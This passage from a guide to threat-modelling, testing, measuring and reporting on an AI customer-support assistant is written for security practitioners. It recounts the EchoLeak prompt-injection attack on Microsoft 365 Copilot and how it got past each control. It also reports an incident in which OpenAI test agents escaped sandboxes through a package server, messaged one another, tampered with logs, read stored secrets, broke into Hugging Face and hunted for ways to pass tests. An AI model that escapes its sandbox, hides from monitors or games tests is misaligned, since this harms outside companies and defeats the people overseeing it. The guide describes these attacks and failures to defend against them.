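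At 5,000 emails a month, 5% of customers send about 58 emails in one week. That is enough to notice a fault that affects one customer in ten, but almost certainly not one that affects one in a thousand. Even 20% of customers send about 470 emails in two weeks. A company with millions of users learns much more from the same procedure.

Attackers may also stay away during those two weeks, so a quiet trial gives little evidence about T1 or T2. The trial is more useful for finding wrong refusals and confusing replies. For T1, the retailer could limit the new version's permissions as well as its customers, for example by starting with a $25 refund ceiling.

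### Rolling back and shutting down

When something goes wrong, the person on call needs to know which actions they can take without asking. From least to most disruptive, the options are:

1. Lower the refund limit or switch off the refund tool. The assistant continues to draft replies.
2. Go back to the last version that passed. The model, prompt and filter go back together, because the team tested them together.
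3. Switch off the assistant and send all email to employees.
4. Revoke the assistant's credentials at the payment company, the order database and the model provider.

The fourth is for a suspected break-in. An attacker who controls the assistant's code can bypass any switch inside it, but the payment company can still refuse a revoked credential.

Going back to an old version does not recover refunds already paid or recall replies already sent. The provider may also have withdrawn the old model, or the old version may contain a flaw that the new one fixed. The team should practise and time each option, including rollback and shutdown, at a quiet time, since an untested procedure may fail when someone needs it.

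### When to reopen the threat model

Some changes add threats that the existing tests don't cover, so the team has to go back to the diagram before it reruns the gates.

| Change | What to ask about the support assistant | Gates to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Does it follow hidden instructions, or believe customers, more readily? | T1 and T2 attack tests |
| New tool | If the assistant can change a delivery address, can an attacker redirect a parcel? | Design review, then build and attack tests |
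| New data source | Can outsiders write to it, as they can with product reviews? | Intake and attack tests |
| New permission | What could an attacker do with a $250 refund limit that $100 prevents? | Design review, T1 build and deployment |
| New user group | If sellers use the assistant, can they see buyers' details? | Design review and T2 |
| Newly published attack | Does the assistant have the same weakness? | The affected attack test, with the new attack added |

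An incident should also prompt a review. The team needs scheduled reviews too, perhaps twice a year, because security gaps often come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, as OpenAI notes. Each change may look too small to prompt a review on its own.

### The provider updates the model

Suppose researchers publish a new way of hiding instructions in attachments, and the provider updates its model in response. On a Tuesday the provider moves every customer to the new version, but keeps the old one available on request for another 30 days. At 9:10 the coordinator receives an unfamiliar model identifier. As the T3 gate requires, it switches off the refund tool and alerts the assistant engineering lead. The assistant continues to draft replies, which employees check as before.

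The team adds the published attack to its T2 tests and runs everything on both versions.

| Test | Old model | New model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to the refund and lookup tools | No failures | No failures | No failures |
| T1: genuine customers obtain undeserved refunds | 6 in 3,000 | 41 in 3,000 | 10 in 3,000 |
| T2: the published attack puts another customer's details in a draft | 9 in 300 | 0 in 300 | 0 in 300 |
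| Legitimate requests that the assistant refuses | 6 in 300 | 5 in 300 | 9 in 300 |

The new model fails T1, and the old one now fails T2. Rolling back would reduce undeserved refunds but would expose customers' details to a published attack. Because the loss from each refund is capped and the harm from a disclosure is not, the lead keeps the new model and looks at its permissions.

The lead leaves the refund tool off, which has a known cost and needs no waiver. The assistant normally issues about 20 refunds a day. Employees need six minutes for each, so issuing them by hand takes two hours a day and costs $60 at $30 an hour. If the tool stayed on, and five customers a day tried to get an undeserved refund and 1.4% succeeded, the expected loss would be at most $7 a day. But the estimate of five a day comes from when such requests rarely worked, and customers who find that they now work will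 try again and tell others.

Most of the 41 successes involve a customer who claims that a parcel never arrived. The team changes the refund tool so that it pays such claims only if the carrier's records show no delivery, and sends the rest to an employee. In the next run, 4 of 3,000 attempts succeed, and a fresh set of emails gives a similar rate. After seven days the team restores the refund tool for 20% of customers, and a week later for everyone.

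The team notes in the T3 row that a model update raised the T1 rate, and adds the false delivery claims to the permanent tests. The head of customer service gets a short report with the failed result, the new rule, the retest and the approximately $420 cost of seven days of manual refunds.

### From an incident back to the register

In that example the gate acted before anyone lost money. After a real incident, the team first has to stop the harm and save the logs, preferably before anyone rebuilds the affected systems. It can then work out where the chain from threat to report broke. The threat may have been missing from the register, the control may have been too weak, the test may not have covered the attack, or nobody may have acted on an alert. These faults need different repairs. For example, adding a new control does little to help if the problem was that nobody acted on an alert.

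The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wants investigations to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the root cause. That last check is easy to neglect under pressure. Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and tries to block the whole class.

The new permanent test should first run on the version from before the repair. If that version passes, the test doesn't detect the flaw.

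### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider's email could make Copilot send internal data out of the organisation without the employee clicking anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

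*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account by the researchers who found the vulnerability. The threat was that text from outside the organisation could direct the model to data inside it. Microsoft had several controls against this, but the researchers got past all of them. A classifier did not recognise the email as an attack because it read like ordinary business mail. A filter that removes outside links from answers did not recognise some ways of writing a link. A browser restriction allowed only approved sites and relied on all of them being safe, but one was a Microsoft service that could pass the data on.

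Microsoft learned of the flaw from Aim. Its own tests had probably not covered this combination of weaknesses, although neither company says so. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers would have found this hard to check, since the employee would have seen no sign of the leak.

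*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May 2025, about four months after the report. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also reportedly gave customers options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. Before that, Ravia writes, Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

In a July 2025 post, Microsoft said it prefers fixed rules that block known ways of sending data out, even when an injection succeeds. The post does not mention EchoLeak, so any link is inference. Microsoft 365 Copilot has had other disclosure flaws since. Microsoft's record of CVE-2026-42824 describes another command injection, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records a further flaw. Microsoft has fixed both. The records are too brief to show whether the causes were related,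 but the flaws are a reason not to consider the problem closed.

In a post with the same title as Ravia's, the programmer Simon Willison describes the general pattern as a combination of private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. The support assistant has the first two, and it could have the third even though replies go only to the address on the customer's account. Suppose the screen on which employees check drafts loads images automatically, and a customer forwards a fake delivery notice from a fraudster. Hidden text in the notice could alter the draft so that opening it sends the customer's order details to the fraudster's server before an employee can check it. The retailer's register has no row for this threat.

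### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The tests ran in sandboxes (environments isolated from other systems), with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tests. The main first-hand sources are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI.

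The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. They exploited flaws in this server to get out of the sandboxes, and used it to leave messages for one another. OpenAI concedes that blocking direct access was not enough when agents could exploit shared services, and calls the coordination between runs unexpected. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

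A data flow diagram that included the package server would probably have shown the way out, though perhaps not the cooperation. This is an inference, because OpenAI does not describe its diagrams. The support assistant's T4 came from a similar gap in its first diagram, which left out the source of its packages.

OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its tests with the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
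|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no escalation |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network, which they traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that someone had administrator access to the package server | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and removed a shared credential; tests resumed on 7 July |
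| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | They began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on the warnings. "Failed to act on" seems more accurate for late June and early July, when the alerts worked and people investigated. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages.

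The restart on 7 July was in effect a gate decision. I infer that the threshold for restarting was wrong, because responders had blocked the flaws they knew about but had left the agents with access to the server. During the delay on 19 July between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. IT Brief Australia reports that Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts, and that linking those alerts exposed the break-in. Hugging Face then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct what had happened. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered its own part on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke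 some stolen credentials and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day and later added dated updates.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from that research environment and is adding two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests. It has also extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use. OpenAI now expects the people on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is defining which behaviour requires escalation and who can decide to stop a test.

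OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it is judging the system on an incident it had already studied, so the result may not hold for the next one.

The retailer could copy the 30-minute rule fairly easily, since its refund tool can stay off overnight. Two other findings, on log tampering and faulty tests, also apply to ordinary test environments. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not change the logs that its monitors rely on, which supports keeping logs out of an agent's reach. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with no legitimate solution apparently kept looking for other ways to pass.

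The retailer's test agents are much less likely to break into another company. But if the test version of the refund tool holds the live payment credential, the first successful test attack will pay out real money. The two incidents therefore suggest two new rows for the retailer's register. Both rows are inferences, and neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has proposed them for an application like this one.

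| Part | T5, from EchoLeak | T6, from the Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hidden text makes a draft send a customer's details to an outside server when an employee opens it | An agent in the test environment reaches live systems or the internet |
| Control | The checking screen shows plain text and loads nothing from outside | The test environment has its own credentials, and a firewall allows only the model provider and the test tools |
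| Permanent test | Open a draft containing an outside image and confirm that its server receives no request | Before each attack test, try to reach the live order database and an outside website |
| Alert | Any outgoing request from the checking screen | Any blocked connection; the person on call can stop the test |
| Report | The head of customer service learns whether earlier drafts could have leaked details | The platform security lead reports failed isolation checks and stopped tests |

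### Retirement

On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model regained administrator access to the package server with a key that earlier activity had left in storage. A forgotten credential keeps working until somebody revokes it, so retiring an application involves revoking its credentials as well as switching it off.

For the support assistant, the team would:

1. Redirect customers' email to employees or to a replacement.
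2. Revoke every credential for the payment company, order database, mail server and model provider, then try each old one and confirm that it fails.
3. Delete the stored emails, drafts, prompt examples and test copies, and get the provider's written confirmation that it has deleted its own copies.
4. Keep only the records it needs for open disputes or legal duties, with an owner and a deletion date.

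A replacement assistant should get new credentials. Reusing the old ones saves about an hour, but it gives the new assistant permissions that nobody has reviewed for it and leaves any forgotten copy of the old credentials working. A customer's email may also remain in a backup for months after the team deletes the original, so the T2 row should stay open until the last backup containing the email expires.

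## Which measurements show whether security is improving?

Suppose the retailer now runs 40 AI applications, including the support assistant and a tool that summarises supplier contracts, and its managers want to know whether these are more secure than they were three months ago. The managers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they have to rely on several indirect measures, some of which can improve while security gets worse.

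### Effort, results and environment

OWASP SAMM, a model for assessing how well an organisation secures its software, sorts metrics into three kinds. Effort metrics measure the work put into security, such as hours of training or code review. Result metrics measure the outcome of that work, such as the number of security incidents. Environment metrics describe what there is to secure, such as the number of applications or lines of code.

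SAMM recommends reading two or three measures together. A sudden rise in known vulnerabilities, for example, may only mean that the organisation has scanned several applications for the first time. The retailer is in a similar position because it launched ten of its AI applications this quarter.

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications | 30 | 40 |
| High-rated threats on their registers | 160 | 220 |
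| High-rated threats with a recent passing test | 112 (70%) | 143 (65%) |

The share of high-rated threats with a recent passing test fell from 70% to 65%, even though it rose in the 30 older applications. In those, 123 of the same 160 threats now have a recent passing test, which is 77%. The ten new applications lowered the overall figure because only 20 of their 60 threats, or 33%, have one. The retailer as a whole is probably more exposed, since the number of high-rated threats without a recent passing test has risen from 48 to 77.

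SAMM suggests that growth in the environment without matching growth in effort or results could indicate a mature and efficient programme. It could also mean that the retailer launched ten applications and hardly anyone tested them. The 33% makes the second explanation more likely, and a record of the hours spent on attack testing the new applications would help confirm it.

### Defining each measure

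Two people can calculate the same percentage from the same records and get different answers. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024), in *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, therefore advise organisations to document each measure in a standard format. This NIST guide suggests recording the formula, the target, the data source, the dates, and who owns, collects and reads the information. The retailer might define seven measures like this:

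| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threat-model coverage | Applications whose threat model the team has reviewed in the last six months and since the last major change | All AI applications in use | Application inventory and threat registers | Application security lead |
| Threats with a control | High-rated threats with a control in the live application | All high-rated threats | Threat registers | Application security lead |
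| Threats with a recent passing test | High-rated threats whose test passed in the last 30 days on the version now live | All high-rated threats | Pipeline test records | Engineering lead for each application |
| Waivers past expiry | Open waivers whose end date has passed | All open waivers | Waiver log | Platform security lead |
| Escape rate | Flaws found only after release | All flaws found in the quarter | Flaw tracker | Application security lead |
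| Average time to detect | Total days from each flaw going live to its discovery | Escaped flaws found in the quarter | Version log and flaw tracker | Security operations lead |
| Average time to repair | Total days from each discovery to a fix in the live application | Escaped flaws repaired in the quarter | Flaw tracker and deployment log | Engineering lead for each application |

A test must have passed on the version now live. If the provider replaces the model on 20 September, a pass from 12 September no longer counts, even though it is less than 30 days old. When behaviour varies between runs, a pass means the attack success rate was below the limit.

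Denominators need as much care as numerators, because the inventory may omit an application that a department set up by itself. If five such applications were missing, threat-model coverage would be 34 of 45 (76%), not the 34 of 40 (85%) that the retailer believes. Microsoft advises organisations to keep an accurate inventory of their development assets and review it regularly. The gap could be large for AI, since Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tools tripled to 45% in a year.

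The number of high-rated threats also depends on judgment. Schroeder and colleagues reserve the word "measurement" for numerical values, which excludes labels such as high, medium and low, and note that such labels work only if everyone understands the scale the same way. The retailer can still use the labels to decide which threats to count, but it should write down what makes a threat high. Schroeder and colleagues also recommend that, where possible, different people collect and own the data. At the retailer, someone outside the refund tool team could take the test results directly from the pipeline.

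OWASP SAMM advises organisations to try out their metrics for a short period before committing to targets, and to identify early which decisions each metric could change. If the retailer would do the same thing whether threat-model coverage was 70% or 90%, it has little reason to collect the figure.

### The retailer's quarter

With these definitions, the quarter looks like this.

| Measure | Count | Result |
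|---|---|---|
| Current threat-model coverage | 34 of 40 applications | 85% |
| Threats with a control | 198 of 220 threats | 90% |
| Threats with a recent passing test | 143 of 220 threats | 65% |
| Waivers past expiry | 2 of 9 waivers | 22% |
| Escape rate | 4 of 16 flaws (12 found before release, 4 after) | 25% |
| Average time to detect | 100 days across 4 flaws | 25 days |
| Average time to repair | 24 days across 4 flaws | 6 days |

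The report should put the 65% first because it is the only one of the three figures that requires someone to have recently attacked the application and failed. A team can reach 85% and 90% by writing documents and installing controls, whether or not the controls work. The 65% also changes quickly enough to be useful, since a team that writes a missing test on Monday can have a result by Tuesday.

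The other 77 threats need different responses, so the report should break them down:

- For 22 threats there is no control yet.
- For 15, a control exists but nobody has written a test.
- For 31, the last pass is more than 30 days old or comes from an earlier version.
- For 9, the latest test failed.

Running the 31 overdue tests may take an afternoon, but the nine failures are more serious. Each went live under one of the nine waivers in the table. Two of those waivers have expired, and the retailer is still running the applications because their pipelines record the expiry date without enforcing it. Nobody currently accepts the known failures in these two applications, so a manager should hear about them before any of the percentages.

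The 65% is also somewhat high, because all 220 threats come from the 34 applications with a current threat model, which have about 6.5 high-rated threats each. If the other six applications have as many each, and none of those threats has a passing test, the result would be 143 of about 259, or 55%. This estimate is rough, but it is a good reason to print the 85% next to the 65%.

### Why a fall from four escapes to two proves little

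Suppose the retailer finds 12 flaws before release each quarter, and four more escape this quarter but only two escape next quarter. The escape rate falls from 25% to 14%, and someone will want to report that as an improvement.

If nothing has changed, and the retailer releases as much software and searches as hard in both quarters, each of the six escapes is equally likely to turn up in either quarter, like a coin toss. The chance that two or fewer turn up in the second quarter is 22 in 64, or 34%. Even a fall from four to none would happen by luck one time in 16.

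Counting escapes over a longer period, such as a year, may still not show whether security is improving. If escapes fell from 16 in one year to 8 in the next, there would be about an 8% chance of a fall at least that large with no real improvement. For a fall from 40 to 20, the chance is below 1%, but a retailer with 40 applications may never have 40 escapes to count. The escape rate is just as uncertain, since four escapes among 16 flaws are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 7% to 52%.

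The four escapes went unnoticed for 6, 11, 23 and 60 days, so most flaws released in the last week of a quarter will appear in the next quarter's figures. A recent release nearly always looks better than an old one because people have had less time to find its flaws. The retailer can correct for this by also grouping flaws by the quarter they went live and updating the old figures as it finds more escapes.

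While the numbers are this small, a sentence describing each escape is more useful than the rate, because two escapes that each disclose a thousand addresses are worse than four that each cost the retailer a $100 refund.

### How the figures mislead

*Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, a paper written from a software vendor's point of view, describes a real case of a measure being manipulated. Managers at one development organisation counted open bug reports every Friday at noon. Product managers closed their bugs at about 11am and reopened them in the afternoon. The paper recommends using several measures together, so that improving one at the expense of security shows up in another.

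Escape rate is especially easy to distort. In the table below, the applications contain exactly the same flaws in every row.

| What the retailer does | Found before release | Found after release | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as it is | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| Stops paying outsiders to attack its live applications | 12 | 1 | 8% |
| Records 24 trivial faults before release | 36 | 4 | 10% |
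| Searches its live applications twice as hard | 12 | 8 | 40% |

The only change that helps customers produces the highest escape rate, while not looking for flaws produces the lowest. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics* describes the same problem with published vulnerability counts: a vendor that finds 80% of its own flaws can cut its count by 80% if it stops looking. The retailer should therefore report the escape rate with the hours spent attacking live applications. It can also test how well the search works by planting ten known flaws in a test copy of an application. If the testers find only three, a low escape rate is very weak evidence that few flaws escaped.

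Threat-model coverage counts threat models without measuring their quality, so a team can raise it by 2.5 percentage points by copying the support assistant's register and changing the name. A useful companion measure is the share of escaped flaws that match a threat already on the register. If only one of this quarter's four escaped flaws was on a register, the threat models are missing threats, however many models the teams have written. Four is a small sample, so someone outside the teams should also read a few registers each quarter.

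The average repair time leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired. The retailer repaired this quarter's four escapes in 3, 5, 6 and 10 days, an average of six days. Two older flaws, open for 80 and 150 days, are not included. If a team repaired the 150-day-old flaw, the average would jump to almost 35 days, and the team would look worse for having repaired it. The median, or middle value, would rise only from 5.5 days to 6, but it also leaves out flaws that are still open. The retailer should report the number of open flaws and the age of the oldest next to either figure.

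According to *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, a developer under pressure to shorten repair times may reclassify a flaw as "not a bug" or fix only the exact case in the report. For the support assistant, that could mean filtering out only the one sentence that tricked the model. The paper suggests counting how often a flaw is reopened because the first repair did not address the cause.

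The other four measures need companions too.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Threats with a control | A line in the prompt counts as a control, even if the model ignores it | The share with a recent passing test |
| Threats with a recent passing test | Teams downgrade difficult threats from high to medium, or remove difficult attacks from the test | Downgrades this quarter and who approved them; changes to the test set |
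| Waivers past expiry | A team that keeps renewing a waiver never lets it expire | Days since the first signature on each open waiver |
| Average time to detect | Flaws that nobody has found do not count, and finding a very old one makes the average worse | The share of escapes that the retailer's own monitoring found before an outsider did |

Seventy-seven threats lack a recent passing test. If teams downgraded 40 of them to medium, the leading figure would rise from 65% to 79% (143 of 180) without anyone running a test.

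Seven measures with companions are a lot for one company to collect. Schroeder and colleagues advise starting with a few and excluding any that neither show how well a control performs nor track a material risk. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics* adds that a metric is worth keeping only if its value to managers exceeds the cost of gathering it. Most of the retailer's figures come from the pipeline and the flaw tracker at little cost, but the planted flaws and the reading of registers take people's time. A small company might do those once a year.

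### What organisations measure in practice

There is more published advice on measuring security than evidence from real measurement programmes. Microsoft says its Security Development Lifecycle uses "data driven KPIs" (key performance indicators) alongside automation and secure defaults, and recommends measuring progress against an organisation's own security requirements. Its account does not name the indicators or give results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they show improvement. The account is also about governing AI-assisted software development rather than attacks on AI applications.

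BSIMM gives more detail about what companies do. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations. According to Black Duck's announcement (2026), these organisations have about 91,200 applications and 223,700 developers, and security professionals collected the data through interviews. The model contains 128 activities, and a company can compare the ones it performs with those of its peers or with its own earlier assessment.

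In SAMM's terms, most of this is effort. A company that adds five activities has done more, but BSIMM does not show whether attackers now succeed less often. Black Duck says repeated assessments let companies demonstrate progress to executives, customers and regulators. That is reasonable as long as the executives understand that the progress is in activities.

BSIMM16 covers software in general, with some findings about AI. Black Duck reports a 10% rise in teams using attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities, a 12% rise in using risk rankings to decide where code from language models is safe to deploy, and a 10% rise in custom review rules for such code. Only the first is clearly relevant to applications like the support assistant. The announcement gives no starting numbers, so a 10% rise could mean one more company or five.

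Repair times come closer to measuring a result. Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) is based on real incidents, and the 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). According to GitLab (2026), the report's median time to fully repair a known-exploited vulnerability rose from 32 to 43 days in a year. "Known-exploited" means that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers already use. Tenable, which contributed data to the report, gives the same two medians in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Slow repairs matter because 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, according to Verizon.

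Verizon's figure of 43 days is a median, but the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls it a mean. A few very old flaws can pull a mean far above the median, so a retailer that compared its own mean with Verizon's median could conclude that it was much slower than everyone else.

Other data from the same study show how much measured repair times depend on the definition used. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed across four editions. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, yet 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. Since 65% had closed by day 28, a median of 43 days cannot describe the same cases. The difference is probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while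 a "full" repair requires the organisation to fix every machine.

SecurityWeek reports that organisations patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38%. If that share also refers to full repairs, the 43-day median can cover only the flaws that organisations finished repairing, because a median across all the flaws cannot be calculated until half are closed. It would then leave out the oldest open flaws, as the retailer's six-day average does. According to Abbasi, the DBIR now tracks the share of flaws still open each week, which avoids this problem.

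The Qualys data also show why SAMM recommends environment metrics. In 2025, organisations patched 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew by 78%, so the share patched early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median number of known-exploited vulnerabilities an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16. The retailer had a similar result when it improved its older applications but ended up with more untested threats.

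According to Abbasi, the DBIR suggests that these repair times may be close to the limit for any process that depends on human triage, scheduled change windows and approval gates. Abbasi concludes that the answer is autonomous repair, but Qualys promotes a model of this kind, so the conclusion needs support from someone with less to gain. The point about gates is still worth taking seriously, and the retailer can check it by separating the days spent writing a fix from the days the fix waits for approval. If most of the time is waiting, the retailer needs a faster route through the gates for urgent repairs.

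None of the repair data is specific to AI applications. It is a fair benchmark for T4, the threat of a compromised package, when the problem is a known flaw in a package such as the PDF reader and the developer has published a corrected version. It is of little use for T1 or T2, because nobody publishes a patch for prompt injection. The retailer has to design its own repair, perhaps by removing a permission or adding a check to the refund tool, and then repeat the attack tests. For those threats, its own figures from earlier quarters are a better comparison than the 43 days.

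## What should be reported, to whom, and who answers for it?

The writer of a security report should start with the decision its reader has to make, because that determines which results belong in the report. Percentages for 40 applications help the retailer's managers decide where to spend money, but they are little use to the head of customer service, who has to decide whether the support assistant may go on issuing refunds next week.

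Suppose the retailer now also sells the assistant to a chain of bookshops for use with its own customers, so that the builder and the deployer there are different companies.

| Reader | What they can decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | What to repair first | The attack emails that worked, the logs and the exact versions |
| Head of customer service | Whether to accept the remaining risk, pay for a repair or switch off a feature | One page with results, waivers, possible losses and a deadline |
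| The bookshop chain | Whether to buy the assistant, and which tools to enable | Test results, known limits and a list of the security tasks it must do itself |
| Shoppers | Whether to put personal details in an email or ask for a person | A plain statement that software reads their email, and quick notice of any disclosure |
| Outside auditors | Whether the retailer's claims match its records | The raw results, the test set and the waiver log, with freedom to choose which cases to check |
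| The public | Whether to believe the claims, and how the product compares with others | The same measures every year, with the test conditions |

An auditor who receives only a summary can check little beyond its arithmetic. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) recommend an independent assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. The assessors should be independent of the teams that develop and run the system.

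The head of customer service can reasonably accept the risk of undeserved refunds (T1), because that department bears the losses. But most of the harm from disclosing a customer's order (T2) falls on the customer, whose address reaches a stranger and who has not agreed to the risk. Someone who answers for customers' privacy should therefore have to approve the T2 risk as well.

### A one-page report

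If the provider's replacement model were running under the 14-day waiver for T1 on 4 December 2026, the head of customer service might receive this page.

| Item | Support assistant, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Accountable person | The head of customer service accepts the T1 risk; the refund tool lead has to repair the fault |
| Tested version | The provider's replacement model, prompt 41 and email filter 2.1, the same versions that are now live |
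| Main threats | T1, undeserved refunds; T2, disclosure of another customer's order |
| T1 result | **Failed.** Genuine customers obtained undeserved refunds in 24 of 3,000 attempts (0.8%, upper bound 1.1%); the limit is 10 |
| T2 result | **Passed.** None of 300 attack emails put another customer's details in a draft (upper bound 1%) |
| Legitimate requests refused | **Passed.** 5 of 300 (1.7%, upper bound 3.5%); the limit is 9 |
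| Not tested | Instructions hidden in photographs; attackers who spend more than two days on the assistant |
| Open waivers | One, for T1. Automatic refunds stop at $25 per order and $500 a day, so the most it can cost is $7,000. It expires at the end of 13 December |
| Incidents since September | No known disclosures. In October a model update failed T1, and seven days of manual refunds cost about $420 |
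| Decision needed | By 13 December, approve a repaired version that has passed, or assign employees to issue refunds from the 14th |

The page should state that the upper bounds are at 95% confidence and assume independent attempts. The T2 row must also state that its rate applies only to attack emails. Otherwise, a reader could multiply 1% by all 5,000 emails that arrive each month and expect 50 disclosures.

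People often leave out the "not tested" row because it makes the work look unfinished. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that a threat model should define what a system does not protect against as well as what it does. After reading that row, the head of customer service might ask whether the assistant needs to accept photographs at all.

The bookshop chain would receive the same results, with the retailer's staffing costs left out and instructions for its own employees added. The engineers would receive the 24 successful emails.

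### Who is responsible for which part

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides responsibility by role. Its *AI Controls Matrix* has separate guidance for three kinds of supplier: the model provider, the application provider (or builder), and the orchestrated service provider, which supplies a platform for connecting and governing models. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) also lists the cloud company that supplies the underlying infrastructure and the AI customer, which corresponds roughly to the deployer.

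CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, divides responsibility differently in its *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which has separate entries for data providers and for serving the model. The retailer can use either scheme as long as its contracts name a company for each task.

The guidance for application providers makes the builder responsible for the application's security, the protection of its data and coordination with suppliers. The customer is responsible for training its staff, complying with policy, monitoring use and reporting incidents. For example, the retailer can show an employee each draft before it goes out, but only the bookshops can train their employees to read it. The builder must set out this division in writing.

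Two companies can still each leave a task undone. Suppose the bookshops' order records include notes on what each customer likes to read. The assistant doesn't need the notes, and the bookshops know best which fields they can remove. OWASP's *General controls*, part of its AI Exchange, allows a provider to leave such work to a deployer that is better placed to do it, as long as the provider communicates this. If the retailer never mentions the notes, each company may assume the other has removed them.

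The Cloud Security Alliance wants the builder to name owners for the connections between components. It suggests one owner for coordinating suppliers, one for data that passes between components and one for enforcing security requirements on suppliers. At a company the size of the retailer, the assistant engineering lead could probably fill all three roles.

### When an update weakens resistance to prompt injection

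Suppose that in March 2027 the provider updates the model again, and the new version is more likely to follow instructions hidden in an email. The retailer repeats its T2 test, and 12 of 300 drafts disclose another customer's details, up from 0 of 300 with the previous version. If the two versions were equally resistant, the chance that all 12 disclosures would come from the new one would be less than 1 in 4,000, so the team can reasonably rule out chance and start on the repair.

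Although the provider made the change, the retailer has to act first because it controls what information the model receives. The disclosed details come from the past email exchanges in the prompt. The retailer's team can replace those with invented examples that day, in both its own copy and the bookshops' copies. It then has to rerun the tests for the other threats, because the model is still more likely to follow strangers' instructions than before the change.

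Only the provider can repair the model or restore the old version, and it should warn the other builders who use the model. The bookshops have to decide whether to keep using the assistant in the meantime. They also have to search the replies they already sent and tell any customer whose details reached somebody else.

None of this goes smoothly unless the companies have agreed on what to send one another.

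| From | To | Notice and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Retailer | The new version's identifier and start date; results for both versions on the same indirect attacks, with the number of attempts; known weaknesses; how long the old version stays available |
| Retailer | Provider | The 12 successful emails, with invented customers; the version identifiers; the success rate on each version |
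| Retailer | Bookshops | What changed, what the retailer has switched off, what employees should look for in drafts, and the result of the retest |

The provider's results can warn the retailer of a problem but can't replace the retailer's own tests.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, service agreements must cover change management, incident communication, logging and the right to audit, among other subjects. The accompanying guidance recommends notification procedures, impact assessments and a way to roll back changes. It also recommends an agreed route for escalating problems that span several suppliers, such as a flaw in a model that affects an application.

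The control does not set a notice period, so the retailer has to work one out. The October repair and the staged return of refunds took 14 days in all. Fourteen days' notice would therefore leave no time for a second failed test, but 30 days' notice would leave enough. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait 30 days, so the contract could let the provider make such fixes at once if it keeps the old version available on request.

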